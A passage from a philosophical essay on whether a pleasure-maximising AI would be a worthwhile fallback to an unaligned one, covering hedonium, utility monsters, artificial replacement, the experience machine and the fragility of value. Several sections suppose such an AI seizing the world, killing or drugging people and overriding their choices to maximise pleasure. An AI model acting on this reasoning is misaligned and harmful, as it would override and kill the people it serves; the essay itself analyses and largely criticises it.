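The machine might hold back if someone could give it a strong enough incentive. In one of Häggström's examples, a stronger AI threatens to destroy a paperclip maximiser unless it switches to preserving ecosystems, and promises it 10¹⁷ paperclips if it agrees. The paperclip maximiser compares how many paperclips each choice would produce and gives up its goal. Knutsson likewise notes that utilitarians have strong tactical reasons to accommodate other people's wishes. But these reasons apply only if other people have some power, and a superintelligence that had already secured itself would have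 little to fear from us.

Knutsson also describes a stranger reason for restraint. In a very large universe, many similar agents may face similar choices. On some theories of rational decision, an agent should treat its own choice as evidence about theirs, so killing everyone on Earth would be evidence that agents elsewhere are more likely to do things it disapproves of. It is hard to say how much this would matter to a machine that objects only to pain and lost pleasure.

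### Does pleasure cost as much energy as pain?

In *Are pain and pleasure equally energy-efficient?*, Shulman gives a further argument for his guess that they are. If a feeling counts only when a mind can reflect on it, remember it and act on it, then pleasure and pain need much the same machinery. He concludes that a colonised galaxy would be good by hedonistic standards if it contained moderately more hedonium than dolorium, and that even weak benevolence might achieve this.

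One of Gwern's objections did not depend on evolution. If a mind cares about the outside world and has accurate information about it, making that mind happy takes as much work as putting the world in order. There are far more disordered states than orderly ones, so producing pleasure would take more work than producing pain. The objection is weaker for minds that live in a simulation, because a machine can arrange a simulated world with little work.

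Knutsson (2017), replying to Shulman, doubts that it makes sense to ask whether pleasure or pain is more energy-efficient while the two have no agreed unit. He compares it to asking the same about fear and pride. One standard proposal takes the smallest difference a person can notice as the unit. A machine could exploit this by building minds that notice huge numbers of tiny differences, and we might not think those minds felt more than we do. Knutsson also points out that the comparison leaves out the cost of designing and building the hardware. Pain machines might be cheaper to make than pleasure machines even if both were equally energy-efficient.

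He adds that the goal under hedonism is the largest sum of pleasure, so individual pleasures need not be intense. Suppose that 100 joules can power either one mind with a pleasure of 50 or forty minds with a pleasure of 2 each. The totals are 50 and 80, so the machine would build the forty minds. A universe of hedonium might therefore consist of vast numbers of mildly contented minds, none of them ecstatic.

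There may also be a limit to pleasure but not to pain. In discussing whether extreme pleasure and extreme pain are equally intense, the Center for Reducing Suffering cites the Epicurean view that pleasure reaches its limit when all pain is gone. If that is right, the best possible hedonium is a mind free of pain, and it could be much less good than dolorium is bad.

Even if a machine tries to avoid pain, its enemies could threaten to create it, as Yudkowsky warned. A commenter on Shulman's post expected hedonium and dolorium to appear together for this reason. Another reader asked whether promises of extreme pleasure might be just as common as threats of pain. The first commenter also expected free competition in space to produce little of either, since colonists who devote their resources to bliss would lose ground to those who use them to expand. If so, a galaxy could fill with hedonium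 only if one power controlled the whole expansion.

### How many minds could there be?

In *How many lives does the future hold?*, Newberry (2021) estimates the size of the future in "human-life-equivalents". For comparison, about 100 billion people have lived so far. The largest figures Newberry discusses come from Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*.

| Scenario | Lives | Main assumptions |
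|---|---|---|
| Humanity stays on Earth | at least 10¹⁴ | 11 billion lives per century for a million years |
| Humanity fills the Solar System | about 10²⁷ | 20 quintillion lives per century for 2.5 billion years |
| All scenarios, weighted by probability | about 10³⁰ | includes some chance of settling other stars and of digital people |
| Biological humans, up to known physical limits | at least 10³⁵ | each star system supports a billion lives per century |
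| Digital people, up to known physical limits | at least 10⁵⁸ | minds run on computers |

Newberry gets the Solar System figure by taking a cautious estimate of how many people Earth can support, multiplying it by the two billion "Earths" of energy that the Sun gives off, and assuming that humanity will last about half as long as the Sun. Newberry's 10³⁰ is an estimate of how many lives to expect, while Bostrom's two figures are estimates of how many there could be.

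Thorstad (2023) argues in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* that calculations of this kind neglect population dynamics. A civilisation may have room for far more people than it ever chooses to create. This is a good reason to distrust forecasts of huge future human populations, but it applies less here, since a pleasure maximiser would create as many minds as it had room for. If it worked, the number of minds might come much closer to the physical limit than it would under human control.

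Bostrom's two figures differ by a factor of 10²³, so nearly all the possible lives are digital. Neither figure is for hedonium. A mind designed only for pleasure might need less energy than a digital person, or more if Armstrong is right about how complex a happy mind must be. Newberry also assumes that a human life remains a meaningful unit over cosmic periods, which is doubtful for a mind that consists of one short experience.

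In *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, Shiller (2026) makes two estimates of how many digital minds there will be in the coming decades, one from how quickly people might adopt them for various uses and one from trends in chip production. He counts systems with observable traits such as agency, personality and intelligence, which make them natural candidates for moral concern but don't show that they feel anything.

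### The utility monster

In 1974, the philosopher Robert Nozick objected to utilitarianism by imagining utility monsters, beings who gain enormously more from any sacrifice than other people lose by it. If a loaf of bread would give you one unit of pleasure and the monster a thousand, a utilitarian should give the monster the bread. The same reasoning applies to everything else you have. Nozick wrote that utilitarianism seems to require that we all be sacrificed "in the monster's maw".

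Derek Parfit replied that we can hardly imagine a life millions of times as good as the best human one. But he thought the same problem arose with population size, because we can easily imagine millions of extra lives. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2020), Shulman and Bostrom argue that digital minds could increase both the number of lives and the quality of each. They prefer the term "super-beneficiary" for a being that is superhumanly efficient at turning resources into well-being, because "monster" is an insulting name for someone who may simply have a very good life.

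"Sharing the World with Digital Minds" describes several ways to create a mind that gets far more welfare than a human from the same resources. A digital mind might need much less energy. If the energy that keeps one human alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year, it would support 120 times as much life. Designers could remove boredom and tolerance, which make repeated pleasures fade. They could also make pleasures as intense as the worst pains, or perhaps more intense than any human brain can feel. If welfare means satisfying preferences, they could create minds that want something trivial, such as the existence of at least fourteen stars.

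Electronic hardware might run a mind thousands or even millions of times as fast as a brain, which would fit thousands of years of experience into one calendar year. But doubling the speed requires nearly twice the hardware, so an AI that maximises total pleasure gains nothing from running one mind at double speed instead of two at normal speed. The fast mind would benefit a great deal, though, because it would experience twice as much life in each calendar year.

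*Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds'*, a post on the EA Forum, objects that Shulman and Bostrom confuse individuals who outweigh us with crowds that do. They define super-beneficiaries as individuals, but the first path they describe is rapid copying, which only makes a crowd. The distinction matters if you think no number of small pleasures can justify taking someone's life. A pleasure-maximising AI would ignore this distinction and displace people to make room for one giant mind or a trillion small ones, whichever needed fewer resources for the same pleasure.

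Experts on digital minds mostly doubt that minds with far more capacity for welfare than humans will soon account for much of all digital welfare. In *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) surveyed 67 people in February and March 2025, including philosophers, AI researchers and forecasters. Participants assumed that somebody creates the first conscious machine-learning system by 2040, and estimated how much of all digital welfare, ten years later, would belong to minds with more than 1,000 times the welfare capacity of a typical human. The most common answer was 0%, the median was 7.5% and the mean was 23.1%.

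A minority gave high answers, which raised the mean above the median. One argument in the survey was that the matter is nearly all or nothing, because even a few such minds would hold most of the welfare. Sceptics said that ten years is too short, that companies would have no commercial reason to create them, and that welfare may grow more slowly than computing power. Some thought that "1,000 times human welfare" had no clear meaning. Caviola and Saad warn that their sample probably contains too many people who consider digital minds important.

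The commercial objection would not apply to a working pleasure maximiser, since it would create such minds for their own sake. Some participants mentioned that utilitarians might also create them deliberately. The machine would also have far longer than ten years. If doubling a mind's hardware less than doubled its pleasure, the only effect would be that the machine would build many small minds instead of a few giant ones. The participants expected many digital minds anyway, and their median estimates implied that these would match the welfare capacity of a billion humans within five years of the first one.

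### Would it be wrong to replace us?

Some philosophers have argued that humanity should let something better replace it. In *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (*Bioethics*), Shiller assumes that we will be able to create artificial minds with every capacity that matters morally and without human faults such as cruelty, ageing and desires that nobody can fulfil. He begins with climate change. Most people think it is wrong to profit from pollution that will greatly harm future generations, even though the people harmed would not have existed under a different policy, because different people would have met and had children.

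Shiller argues that if we must not make the future much worse for a small gain, we also have reason to make it much better for a small sacrifice. He finds no good way to accept the first principle and reject the second. The difference between harming people and failing to benefit them doesn't help, because each policy would bring different people into existence, and none of them would have been better off under the other policy. He also argues that artificial beings could live better lives than we could with the same limited land, energy and effort. He concludes that once we can create such beings, we should arrange for our own species to end.

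Shiller's plan is much gentler than what a pleasure maximiser would do. He rules out forcing replacement on living people and asks nobody to kill themselves. Each generation would have fewer human children, though anyone who wanted natural children could have them, and the last humans would have artificial companions. He leaves open whether this is a duty or merely the decent thing to do. He accepts that filling the planet with identical artificial creatures would lose something of value, however good their lives were. The beings he has in mind fall in love, write novels and overcome obstacles, so his argument supports a varied civilisation rather than hedonium.

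He considers the objection that we could improve humans instead. He answers that starting afresh is probably easier than repairing bodies and minds that did not evolve to be repaired, and that even perfect humans would need a lot of food and space. He replies to those who value human diversity that artificial beings could vary far more, and that small communities of humans could survive if the species matters in itself. He accepts that a critic may treat the conclusion as a reason to reject one of his premises. He thinks the most reasonable one to reject is the assumption that artificial minds are possible, or that we could ever know we had created them.

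Philosophers often dismiss negative utilitarianism, the view that we should only minimise suffering, because it would approve of painlessly killing everyone. Knutsson argues that ordinary total utilitarianism has the same problem. In his example "Suboptimal Earth", someone can kill all humans and replace them with beings whose total welfare is greater, possibly only slightly. In "Suboptimal Paradise", the victims live in a world without suffering, and utilitarianism still implies that killing them would be right if their replacements had a little more welfare.

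Utilitarians can reply that replacement isn't so terrible. The Swedish utilitarian Torbjörn Tännsjö has imagined a starry sky in which every light is a blissful robot, and hopes that such beings will one day take our place, though he may be thinking of a peaceful succession. Knutsson finds killing much easier to accept when it prevents something bad, as when a vet puts down an injured animal or a police officer shoots an attacker. Creating more happiness doesn't seem to him a good enough reason to kill.

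A second reply is that killing everyone would hardly ever be the best choice in practice, and Knutsson agrees that a careful, peaceful approach to advanced AI might well be best for utilitarians too. Utilitarians can also say that people get better results by following ordinary moral rules than by calculating. Knutsson answers that utilitarianism would still count killing everyone as right whenever it produced the best result, whatever rules people usually followed. Neither reply helps the builders of a pleasure maximiser much, because they would be making a machine that calculates directly and giving it the opportunity that the thought experiment describes.

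Knutsson concludes only that these examples count against total utilitarianism at least as much as they count against negative utilitarianism. A committed utilitarian can accept both results. But Knutsson's examples are disturbing because they involve force, which Shiller's defence of replacement excludes. A pleasure maximiser would use force whenever that was the quickest way to increase pleasure.

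### Which people count?

The disagreement depends partly on population ethics, the study of how to value lives that may or may not exist. Total utilitarians hold the total view, which treats new and existing lives alike. On a person-affecting view, an outcome is better only if it is better for somebody, and creating a happy person does not make up for harming someone who already exists.

Suppose that eight billion people could each enjoy another 50 good years, and that a pleasure maximiser kills them and creates 10⁵⁸ happy lives. On the total view, the loss of 400 billion years of good life is negligible compared with the gain. On a simple person-affecting view, only that loss counts, because the new minds would have lost nothing by never existing. As *Summary of 'Sharing the World With Digital Minds'* explains, people who think that adding happy people is good will probably want to create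 super-beneficiaries, while for those who deny it, the answer depends on what existing people gain from it.

Shiller's argument relies on a well-known weakness of person-affecting views. If harm requires a victim who would otherwise have been better off, heavy pollution may harm nobody in the distant future. Many people find that hard to believe, so they give at least some weight to the quality of future lives, whoever lives them. That gives them some reason to welcome better successors, but it doesn't commit them to killing the people who are already here.

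A person-affecting view also changes the comparison with an ordinary unaligned AI. If both machines would kill everyone, hedonium is no better than paperclips on this view, and the fallback has no value. If the unaligned AI might spare people, the fallback does harm. For example, if there is a 5% chance that everyone would survive the unaligned AI, replacing it with a pleasure maximiser that is certain to kill everyone would cause an expected 0.05 × 8 billion = 400 million extra deaths. The fallback would therefore need a different goal to help the people now alive.

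### Amendments that would spare people

A machine that gave weight only to people alive at launch would have a strong reason to keep them alive, and could give each of them billions of years of pleasure. Shulman and Bostrom's point about speed matters here because faster hardware lets an existing mind gain more from the same stretch of time. The machine would probably move people onto computers, speed them up and enlarge their capacity for pleasure until each was a utility monster.

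For a total utilitarian, the loss depends on how much pleasure one mind can hold. If there is no limit, eight billion people expanded into giant minds might enjoy nearly as much as 10⁵⁸ ordinary minds, but if the limit is low, almost all the possible value is lost. For everyone else, the main danger is that the giant minds would no longer be us. Shulman and Bostrom warn that radical changes to a human mind could destroy personal identity. The machine would need a definition of "the same person", and a loose one would let it delete you and count the hedonium that replaced you as the same person.

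The machine would give no weight to children born after launch, so it would let them suffer or die if caring for them reduced the pleasure it does count. It could also build workers that feel pain, and their pain would not count either. The builders might fix this by counting new minds' pain but not their pleasure. Each birth could then lower the machine's total but never raise it, so the machine would prevent births.

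**Penalising death.** The machine would subtract a fixed amount, *K*, from its score for every person who dies. To protect anyone, *K* has to exceed what the machine could gain by killing them, and the builders must choose it before anyone knows how efficient hedonium will be. If keeping people alive meant giving up all the sunlight that will reach Earth over the Sun's remaining five billion years, *K* would have to outweigh about 60 trillion century-long lives for each person now alive, which is what that light could support at the brain's level of efficiency. A smaller *K* would be enough if the machine could pack everyone into a shelter that uses few resources, as it probably would.

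Making *K* infinite doesn't solve the problem. Every plan carries some chance that someone will die, so every plan would have an expected value of minus infinity, and the machine couldn't choose between them. If it instead minimised deaths first and considered pleasure only to break ties, its goal would hardly be about pleasure. The safest way to prevent deaths might be to keep people unconscious in armoured tanks and stop them from having children, since everyone who is born can die. The builders would also have to specify whether switching off a happy program counts as a death. If it does, the machine may never be able to replace its first, inefficient batch of hedonium.

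**The machine could keep humans alive in drugged bliss**, which is close to the future that Yitz imagined. It would give up little energy if it left people only Earth, since the planet receives about one two-billionth of the Sun's output. Some supporters of hedonium would go further and leave alone every solar system that contains life, and Bostrom has suggested dividing the universe so that humanity keeps a small part of it. The drugged people on Earth would lose everything except pleasure, including any say in what happened to them.

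A machine that maximises total pleasure won't make even this small sacrifice unless its goal requires it, and the outcome would then depend heavily on how the requirement is worded. "Keep the human species alive" would allow it to kill all but a few people, since small communities like Shiller's would be enough to preserve the species. "Keep every living human alive and happy" is better, but people's bodies would limit their pleasure. Shulman and Bostrom expect that making biological humans much happier could require brain surgery or constant adjustment of drugs, and would take more resources than building happy minds from scratch. The machine would therefore replace people's brains piece by piece with something more efficient, as far as its definition of "human" allowed.

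## Is a world of pure pleasure a good world?

Suppose a pleasure-maximising AI works, replaces humanity and fills the universe with hedonium. To justify the fallback, this outcome only has to be better than an empty universe, because the alternative is a universe of paperclips, which is worth about as much as an empty one. Philosophers usually ask whether a universe of hedonium would be the best possible outcome, which depends on whether hedonism is true, but the fallback doesn't require it to be the best.

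If an empty universe or one full of paperclips has a value of 0, hedonium 10 and a flourishing civilisation 1,000, then hedonism is false, but replacing paperclips with hedonium still gains 10. Many well-known objections to hedonism only show that hedonium is worth far less than a flourishing civilisation. A few would imply that it is worth nothing, and those matter most when considering the fallback.

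### The case for hedonism

Someone who burns a hand on a stove doesn't seem to need a moral theory to know that the pain is bad. Rawlette bases her hedonism on experiences like this one, and defends it in an 80,000 Hours interview, *Sharon Hewitt Rawlette on why pleasure and pain are the only things*. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith sets out the reasoning in *Against meta-ethical hedonism* in order to reject it. According to this argument, we know the goodness of pleasure directly, as we know no other supposed value, and direct knowledge isn't open to the usual doubts about how anyone could detect moral facts. So we have good reason to believe in the value of pleasure, and no comparable reason to believe in any other value. Hedonists compare this direct knowledge to seeing red, since you can be wrong about whether a tomato is red, but hardly about how it looks to you.

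The philosopher Neil Sinhababu adds an argument from moral disagreement. People have held incompatible beliefs about honour, sex, property and the gods, so he concludes that most of them must have been wrong and that whatever produces moral beliefs must be unreliable. He argues that examining one's own feelings is more reliable, and that it supports only the belief that pleasure is good and pain is bad.

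In *The Point of View of the Universe* (2014), Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer appeal to evolution. Parents who put their own children first left more descendants, so the belief that we should do this would have spread whether or not it was true. Impartial concern for everyone's good is harder to explain this way, and they think evolution gives us less reason to doubt it.

Carlsmith is willing to assume that we know our feelings directly, but he replies that we learn from this only how things are, not that we ought to promote any feeling. If goodness is something beyond the natural world, we can't find it by inspecting a feeling, which is part of that world. If goodness is a natural property, we still have to work out which one, and knowing how pleasure feels doesn't settle that. Similarly, you can know exactly how red looks without knowing whether it is the best colour.

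The evolutionary argument also undermines the belief it is meant to defend, that pleasure is good. Animals that sought pleasure and avoided pain usually ate well and stayed uninjured, so evolution would have made us value pleasure whether or not it was good. Carlsmith makes a similar point about goodness that lies outside nature and has no effects. If eating bricks had this goodness instead of pleasure, our moral beliefs would be exactly the same. Hedonists can answer that they rely on the feeling itself and not on an evolved belief about it, but then they must again explain how to get from how something feels to what we ought to do.

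Bramble, in *A New Defense of Hedonism about Well-Being*, starts from a different principle, that something can benefit or harm a being only if it affects that being's experience. Many people find this plausible. But van der Deijl (2018), in *Is pleasure all that is good about experience?*, argues that experiences can be valuable for reasons other than pleasure, so one can accept the principle and still reject hedonism. If he is right, a machine that maximised pleasure would leave out part of what makes a life good, even if only experience matters.

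None of these arguments comes close to proving that pleasure is the only good, but the case for the fallback doesn't depend on that claim. Its critics mostly accept that pleasure has some value. Carlsmith, who isn't a hedonist, writes that he likes pleasure a lot and that our conviction that it is good is unusually strong.

### Is the distaste only unfamiliarity?

Many people find hedonium repellent, and its defenders think this is because they imagine it badly. Carlsmith says these people picture a twitching laboratory rat on a heroin drip, whereas the best possible pleasure would feel like "something oceanic, titanic, breathtaking".

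In an online debate, one defender of universal bliss compared it to the Christian heaven, which many people would like to enter. The defender thought our distaste for such bliss suits a world in which anyone who stops exploring and working soon gets into trouble. If a superintelligence kept everyone safe, the defender argued, pleasure would no longer be dangerous, but we would still feel the distaste. Another participant asked people who didn't want permanent bliss how they could know, since they had never tried it.

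A trial might not tell us much, because someone whose brain a machine had altered would probably want to continue, just as someone addicted to a drug does. Another participant explained the distaste without appealing to habit. If he were about to fall off a cliff, he would want you to satisfy your desire to save him by pulling him back, not by altering your brain so that you believed you had saved him while he fell to his death. The desire is about him, and a pleasant feeling doesn't fulfil it. But he also said that if nothing he did could make any difference, he might as well accept the bliss. Part of his objection was therefore to what people would neglect while they enjoyed themselves.

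Unfamiliarity can also make hedonium seem better than it is. Carlsmith's description includes laughter, victory and love, which readers naturally imagine as part of someone's life. But as Knutsson pointed out, the most total pleasure might come from enormous numbers of mildly contented minds. Both those who are repelled by hedonium and those who long for it may be imagining something the machine would not build.

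### The experience machine

In 1974, Robert Nozick asked readers to imagine a machine that could give them any experience they wanted. You would think and feel that you were writing a great novel or making a friend while you floated in a tank with electrodes attached to your brain. In his 1989 version, the choice is for life, you would forget having made it, and other people could use machines too, so you needn't stay out to help them. Nozick expected most people to refuse. If they do, and the best explanation is that contact with reality is good in itself, pleasure isn't the only thing that makes a life go well.

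Philosophers treated this as a decisive refutation for decades. *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!* (Weijers, 2013) lists 28 who said or implied that it was one. More recently, several researchers have tested whether people refuse for the reason Nozick gave. They suspect status quo bias, an irrational preference for leaving things as they are. Weijers considers this the best explanation in *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments*.

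In 2010, Felipe De Brigard reversed the choice by asking 72 American students to imagine learning that they were already in a machine, and to say whether they wanted to leave. He told one group nothing about their real lives, a second that in real life they were prisoners in a maximum-security prison, and a third that in real life they were multimillionaire artists in Monaco.

Weijers gave one group of students Nozick's scenario and another a story about a stranger called Boris. Boris has unknowingly spent half his life in a machine and half in reality, and most of his enjoyable experiences came from the machine. He must now choose one permanently. In *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, Rowland (2017) used a version in which Boris would be equally happy either way. In *There's No Place Like Home*, Weijers (2019) asked some people whether they would enter a machine, and asked others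 the same question after adding that all their family and friends had entered machines of their own.

| Researcher | Choice | People | Chose the machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weijers | Nozick's scenario | 79 | 16% |
| De Brigard | Stay in the machine, real life unknown | 24 | 46% |
| De Brigard | Stay in the machine, or go to prison | 24 | 87% |
| De Brigard | Stay in the machine, or be rich in Monaco | 24 | 50% |
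| Weijers | Boris, happier in the machine | 77 | 55% |
| Rowland | Boris, equally happy in both | 81 | 10% |
| Weijers | Enter a machine yourself | 140 | 42% |
| Weijers | The same, with family and friends in their own machines | 101 | 68% |

These results make Nozick's argument much weaker. If contact with reality mattered more to people than anything else, far more than half of De Brigard's students should have chosen Monaco. According to The Chronicle of Higher Education, De Brigard concluded that people value the life they are used to, even if it is entirely virtual. He defends that view again in *Reality Doesn't Matter* (2025), adding risk aversion as a possible cause and pointing to people who find meaning in virtual worlds such as Second Life. But each of his student groups had only 24 members, so one student could move a result by four percentage points.

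Status quo bias is probably only part of the explanation. Weijers's 2019 slides divide the 40-point gap between Nozick's scenario and the Boris story into three steps. Removing irrelevant details accounts for 16 points, choosing for a stranger instead of oneself for 12, and giving the stranger a past in the machine for another 12. The last step directly targets this bias, and the second may also reduce it, so the bias might explain 12 to 24 of the 40 points.

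The philosopher Basil Smith offers a rival explanation, that people reasonably want to keep the people and places they love. The jump from 42% to 68% when family and friends have already gone fits his view well. It also suggests that many people who refuse the machine care more about a few people than about reality in general.

Some refusals had little to do with Nozick's question. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*, Weijers found that 34% of those who refused had rejected one of the conditions, for example by worrying that the machine would break down. In a study by Guido Löhr, failures of imagination affected 46% of the philosophers who chose reality and 39% of the other people who did. When Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven replaced the machine with a mood-changing pill, acceptance rose from 29% to 53%, but this tests something different because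 the pill leaves you in contact with the world.

Rowland's result is harder for hedonists to explain. He argues that someone can value reality for its own sake but value pleasure more, and would then choose the machine whenever it offered much more pleasure. To detect such people, he made the two lives equally pleasant, and 73 of 81 people chose reality. The encyclopedia objects that he gave no option for "it makes no difference", which is what a hedonist should say. Rowland had anticipated this. He had asked people to explain their choices, and only one of the 73 said that the choice made no difference. People who saw no difference should also have split about evenly between the two options. The survey was small, and some people may have chosen reality just to break a tie, but the most natural reading is that most people give reality some weight.

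That counts against hedonism but barely affects the case for the fallback, because in all these experiments the alternative to the machine is a human life in reality, usually a tolerable one. De Brigard's prison scenario is the closest to the fallback, since it offers a choice between pleasure and something bad, and 87% of participants chose to stay with the pleasure.

A machine that simulates a whole life is also much richer than hedonium. Inglis (2021), in *The Universal pure pleasure machine*, points out that people might enter Nozick's machine for the sake of truth, beauty or philosophy. She therefore describes a machine that gives pure pleasure with no simulated world, and connects everyone to it. Only about 5% of respondents thought this would be a good future to achieve. This is the best evidence we have that people would reject something like hedonium as a goal. But respondents may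 have compared it with the futures they hope for, and someone could reject it as a goal and still prefer it to a universe with nobody in it.

A further problem is that it seems wrong to force pleasure on people. In one of Carlsmith's examples, a physicist called Phoebe has signed a notice refusing to enter an experience machine and hung a copy on her front door. Her neighbour Allan, a hedonist, drugs her and puts her in one anyway. She has more pleasure there, but a witness feels that Allan has done something terrible to her, because the choice was hers. Rawlette thinks that a hedonist should not override people's autonomy, except in situations so unlike the standard examples that doing so would no longer seem strange. Hedonists usually say this because people who force pleasure on others tend to make mistakes, cause fear and set bad precedents. A superintelligence that had taken over the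 world could avoid all of these, so this argument would not apply to it. Phoebe's case illustrates what is wrong with turning our world into hedonium by force. It is a weaker objection to hedonium itself, since the new minds never refused anything.

### Wanting is not the same as liking

One argument against building a pleasure maximiser is that people who refuse a version of the experience machine seem to want something besides pleasure. The brain handles wanting and liking by partly separate pathways, as Muehlhauser and Helm mentioned when they discussed reward. This counts against the objection a sceptic might raise, that these people are mistaken about their own motives and really want only pleasure.

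Researchers can measure liking from facial expressions and wanting from how hard an animal works for a reward. Rats and human infants both lick their lips when they taste sugar and gape when they taste something bitter. Mice with raised dopamine work harder for sweet food but show no more signs of enjoying it. Chocolate milk tastes as good to people with Parkinson's disease, who have lost many of their dopamine neurons, as it does to other people. Rats that normally dislike very salty water will want it the first time they are short of salt, before they have ever enjoyed it. So animals, including humans, can want things for reasons other than the pleasure they have had from them.

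These findings refute psychological hedonism, the claim that people desire only pleasure. An ethical hedonist can accept all of them, because ethical hedonism is a claim about what is good. If a smoker still craves cigarettes but no longer enjoys them, most people don't think another one makes his life go better just because he wants it. The gap between wanting and liking can therefore be used to support either side, because it shows that we want more than pleasure and also that some of what we want is worthless to us.

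The finding matters a lot for an AI aimed at human volition, because that AI is supposed to give people what they would want on reflection, and a pleasure maximiser wouldn't. But people who consider the fallback have already given up hope of building an AI that does, and wanting other things as well doesn't make pleasure worthless.

### Haydn and the oyster

An old objection, which Bramble calls the "philosophy of swine", is that hedonism treats people as if they were pigs, with nothing better to aim for than pleasant sensations. The philosopher Roger Crisp sharpens it with a thought experiment. You are a soul waiting to be born, and an angel offers you a choice between two lives. One is that of the composer Joseph Haydn, who wrote wonderful music, enjoyed success and lived to 77. The other is that of an oyster, which feels only a faint sensual pleasure, like floating drunk in a warm bath.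 You choose Haydn. The angel then offers to make the oyster's life as long as you like.

If pleasures add up, some length must be enough. Suppose Haydn gets 1,000 units of pleasure a year and the oyster 0.01. Haydn's total is

77 × 1,000 = 77,000,

and the oyster overtakes him after 77,000 / 0.01 = 7.7 million years. Most people would still rather be Haydn. The example is very close to hedonium, because a maximiser doesn't care how it spreads the total. If 7.7 million oysters lived for a little over a year each, it would prefer them to one Haydn.

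In the nineteenth century, John Stuart Mill answered this by arguing that some pleasures are of a higher kind, and that people who know both kinds wouldn't give up the higher for any quantity of the lower. On this view Haydn's life is better than the oyster's, however long the oyster lives, but pleasure becomes much harder to maximise because no single number can represent it. The view also has a problem with gradual changes. In a long series of lives between Haydn's and the oyster's, each slightly less refined than the one before but a thousand times as long, each step looks like an improvement, yet the last life is supposed to be worse than the first. Anyone who agrees with Mill must accept that at some point a tiny loss of refinement outweighs any gain in length, and it is hard to say where.

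Other hedonists would choose the oyster. They can point out that we imagine being bored, while the oyster never is, and that nobody can feel the difference between a million years and a billion. This explains part of our reluctance to choose the oyster. Our intuitions about enormous numbers are bad and probably undervalue a very long, mild pleasure. But some people would still choose Haydn after allowing for this, because they want what his life contains, such as the music, the friendships and the sense of having made something.

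Whichever side is right, the angel lets you choose between Haydn's life and the oyster's. The fallback is more like a case where Haydn's life has gone to someone else, and you can either be the oyster or not exist. Preferring Haydn's life to the oyster's gives you no reason to refuse the oyster's life in that case. You could think that no number of oysters equals one Haydn and still think an ocean of contented oysters is better than an ocean with no life in it.

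### How much is lost with one part of value?

Yudkowsky argues that human values are complex and, more strongly, that value is "fragile". Carlsmith, in an essay on who should control the future, quotes him as saying that there is more than one dimension of value where "if just that one thing is lost, the Future becomes null". A civilisation without boredom, for example, might repeat one perfect experience forever. One that didn't care about contact with reality might put everyone in experience machines, and one without consciousness might build splendid cities with nobody to enjoy them.

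A world of hedonium could easily lack the first two. If Yudkowsky is right that losing any one of these leaves almost nothing of value, then hedonium is scarcely better than paperclips, and the objection applies to the fallback as well as to hedonism.

In Carlsmith's reconstruction of the argument, two measures can agree in ordinary cases but diverge when someone searches hard for extremes. Among people alive today, those with the most pleasure tend to have friends, health and interesting work too, so pleasure is a reasonable guide to how well a life is going. But an AI would search among all possible arrangements of matter. The arrangement with the most pleasure would not necessarily include friends or work, just as the tallest person in the world is not necessarily the best basketball player. Researchers call this extremal Goodhart, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who warned that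 measures stop being useful once people aim for them.

Carlsmith thinks the argument isn't conclusive, because someone would have to explain much more carefully when two measures stop agreeing. He also repeats the AI researcher Katja Grace's objection that Yudkowsky's examples are rather unusual. Removing consciousness from a civilisation is not a small change to its values, so it doesn't follow that most small changes would be as bad.

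How good a world of hedonium would be depends a lot on how the parts of value combine. Yudkowsky adds them in his simplified picture of human motivation, while Forethought discusses multiplying them. Suppose value has only three parts, pleasure, knowledge and friendship, and hedonium scores 1,000, 0 and 0 on them. Its total value is 1,000 if the scores are added and 0 if they are multiplied.

Multiplying the value of pleasure by the value of other goods has some appeal, because endless knowledge in a world of misery seems worthless. But a contented sheep has no science or art, so a strict product gives its contentment no value, and most people think it is good for the sheep to be content. A more plausible view is that other goods increase the value of pleasure but aren't necessary for it to have any. On that view, hedonium would still be worth something.

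William MacAskill and his colleagues at Forethought argue in their 2025 series *Better Futures* that a near-best future is a narrow target. Even a free, rich and peaceful civilisation might lose most of its potential value through one serious moral mistake, such as treating digital minds badly. Multiplication shows how quickly small failures could add up. If a future's value is the product of ten factors and it reaches 80% of the ideal on each, it achieves only

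0.8¹⁰ ≈ 11%

of the best possible value. Hedonists face a narrow target too. If the builders' definition of pleasure leads to a kind of hedonium that yields a thousandth as much real pleasure per joule as the best kind, the universe achieves 0.1% of what it could have. All this is a strong reason not to choose hedonium if anything better is available. For the fallback, though, 0.1% of a vast amount may still be a great deal more than nothing.

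### The discomfort of extreme optimisation

Carlsmith worries that the fragility argument applies to people as well as AIs. Some of his friends would endorse a universe of bliss or a life in experience machines. If small differences in values are disastrous under extreme optimisation, then these friends and Yudkowsky are like paperclip maximisers to one another, unless their values would converge on reflection. Even hedonists might split into groups that wanted slightly different substances, hedonium-1 and hedonium-2, and saw each other's universe as nearly worthless.

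He borrows a comparison from the writer Scott Alexander, who likens moral theories to train lines in the San Francisco area. Between Balboa Park and West Oakland, all the lines share a track, so it doesn't matter which one you take. After that they split, with one going to Richmond and another to Warm Springs, on opposite sides of the map. Similarly, nearly every moral theory agrees that we should give to charity and not steal from the poor, but taken to their limits, the theories lead to completely different universes. Classical utilitarians would fill the universe with bliss, while negative utilitarians would be content with an empty one.

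On this view, people are right to feel uneasy about hedonium, but pleasure has little to do with it. They would feel similarly uneasy about any universe that a single mind had rearranged to maximise a single measure. Carlsmith thinks that many people would make a future much better than paperclips if they had that power. But we have never had to test this, because we live together under laws and a balance of power as well as shared values. He suggests that much of the alignment problem is about one agent getting so much power that everything depends on its exact values.

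A committed hedonist can reply that discomfort with a world of pure pleasure is no argument against it. If one arrangement of matter really is the best, refusing to produce it because it looks extreme wastes nearly all the value in the universe. But this reply holds only if the hedonist is right about the theory of value, the definition of pleasure and how to measure it. Extreme optimisation is a bad way to pursue the best world because it removes the room for error that normally lets people notice a mistake and recover from it. That danger doesn't settle whether hedonium, once it exists, is better than an empty universe.

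### Pleasure without happy lives

Utilitarians often describe the future they hope for as one with a vast number of happy lives. At present, producing more pleasure mostly means producing more or better lives, since only creatures with lives feel pleasure. An advanced machine could produce pleasure without producing whole lives. It might simulate the moment when someone hears "yes" to a marriage proposal and run it in a loop, which would take much less computation than simulating the years of love that led up to it.

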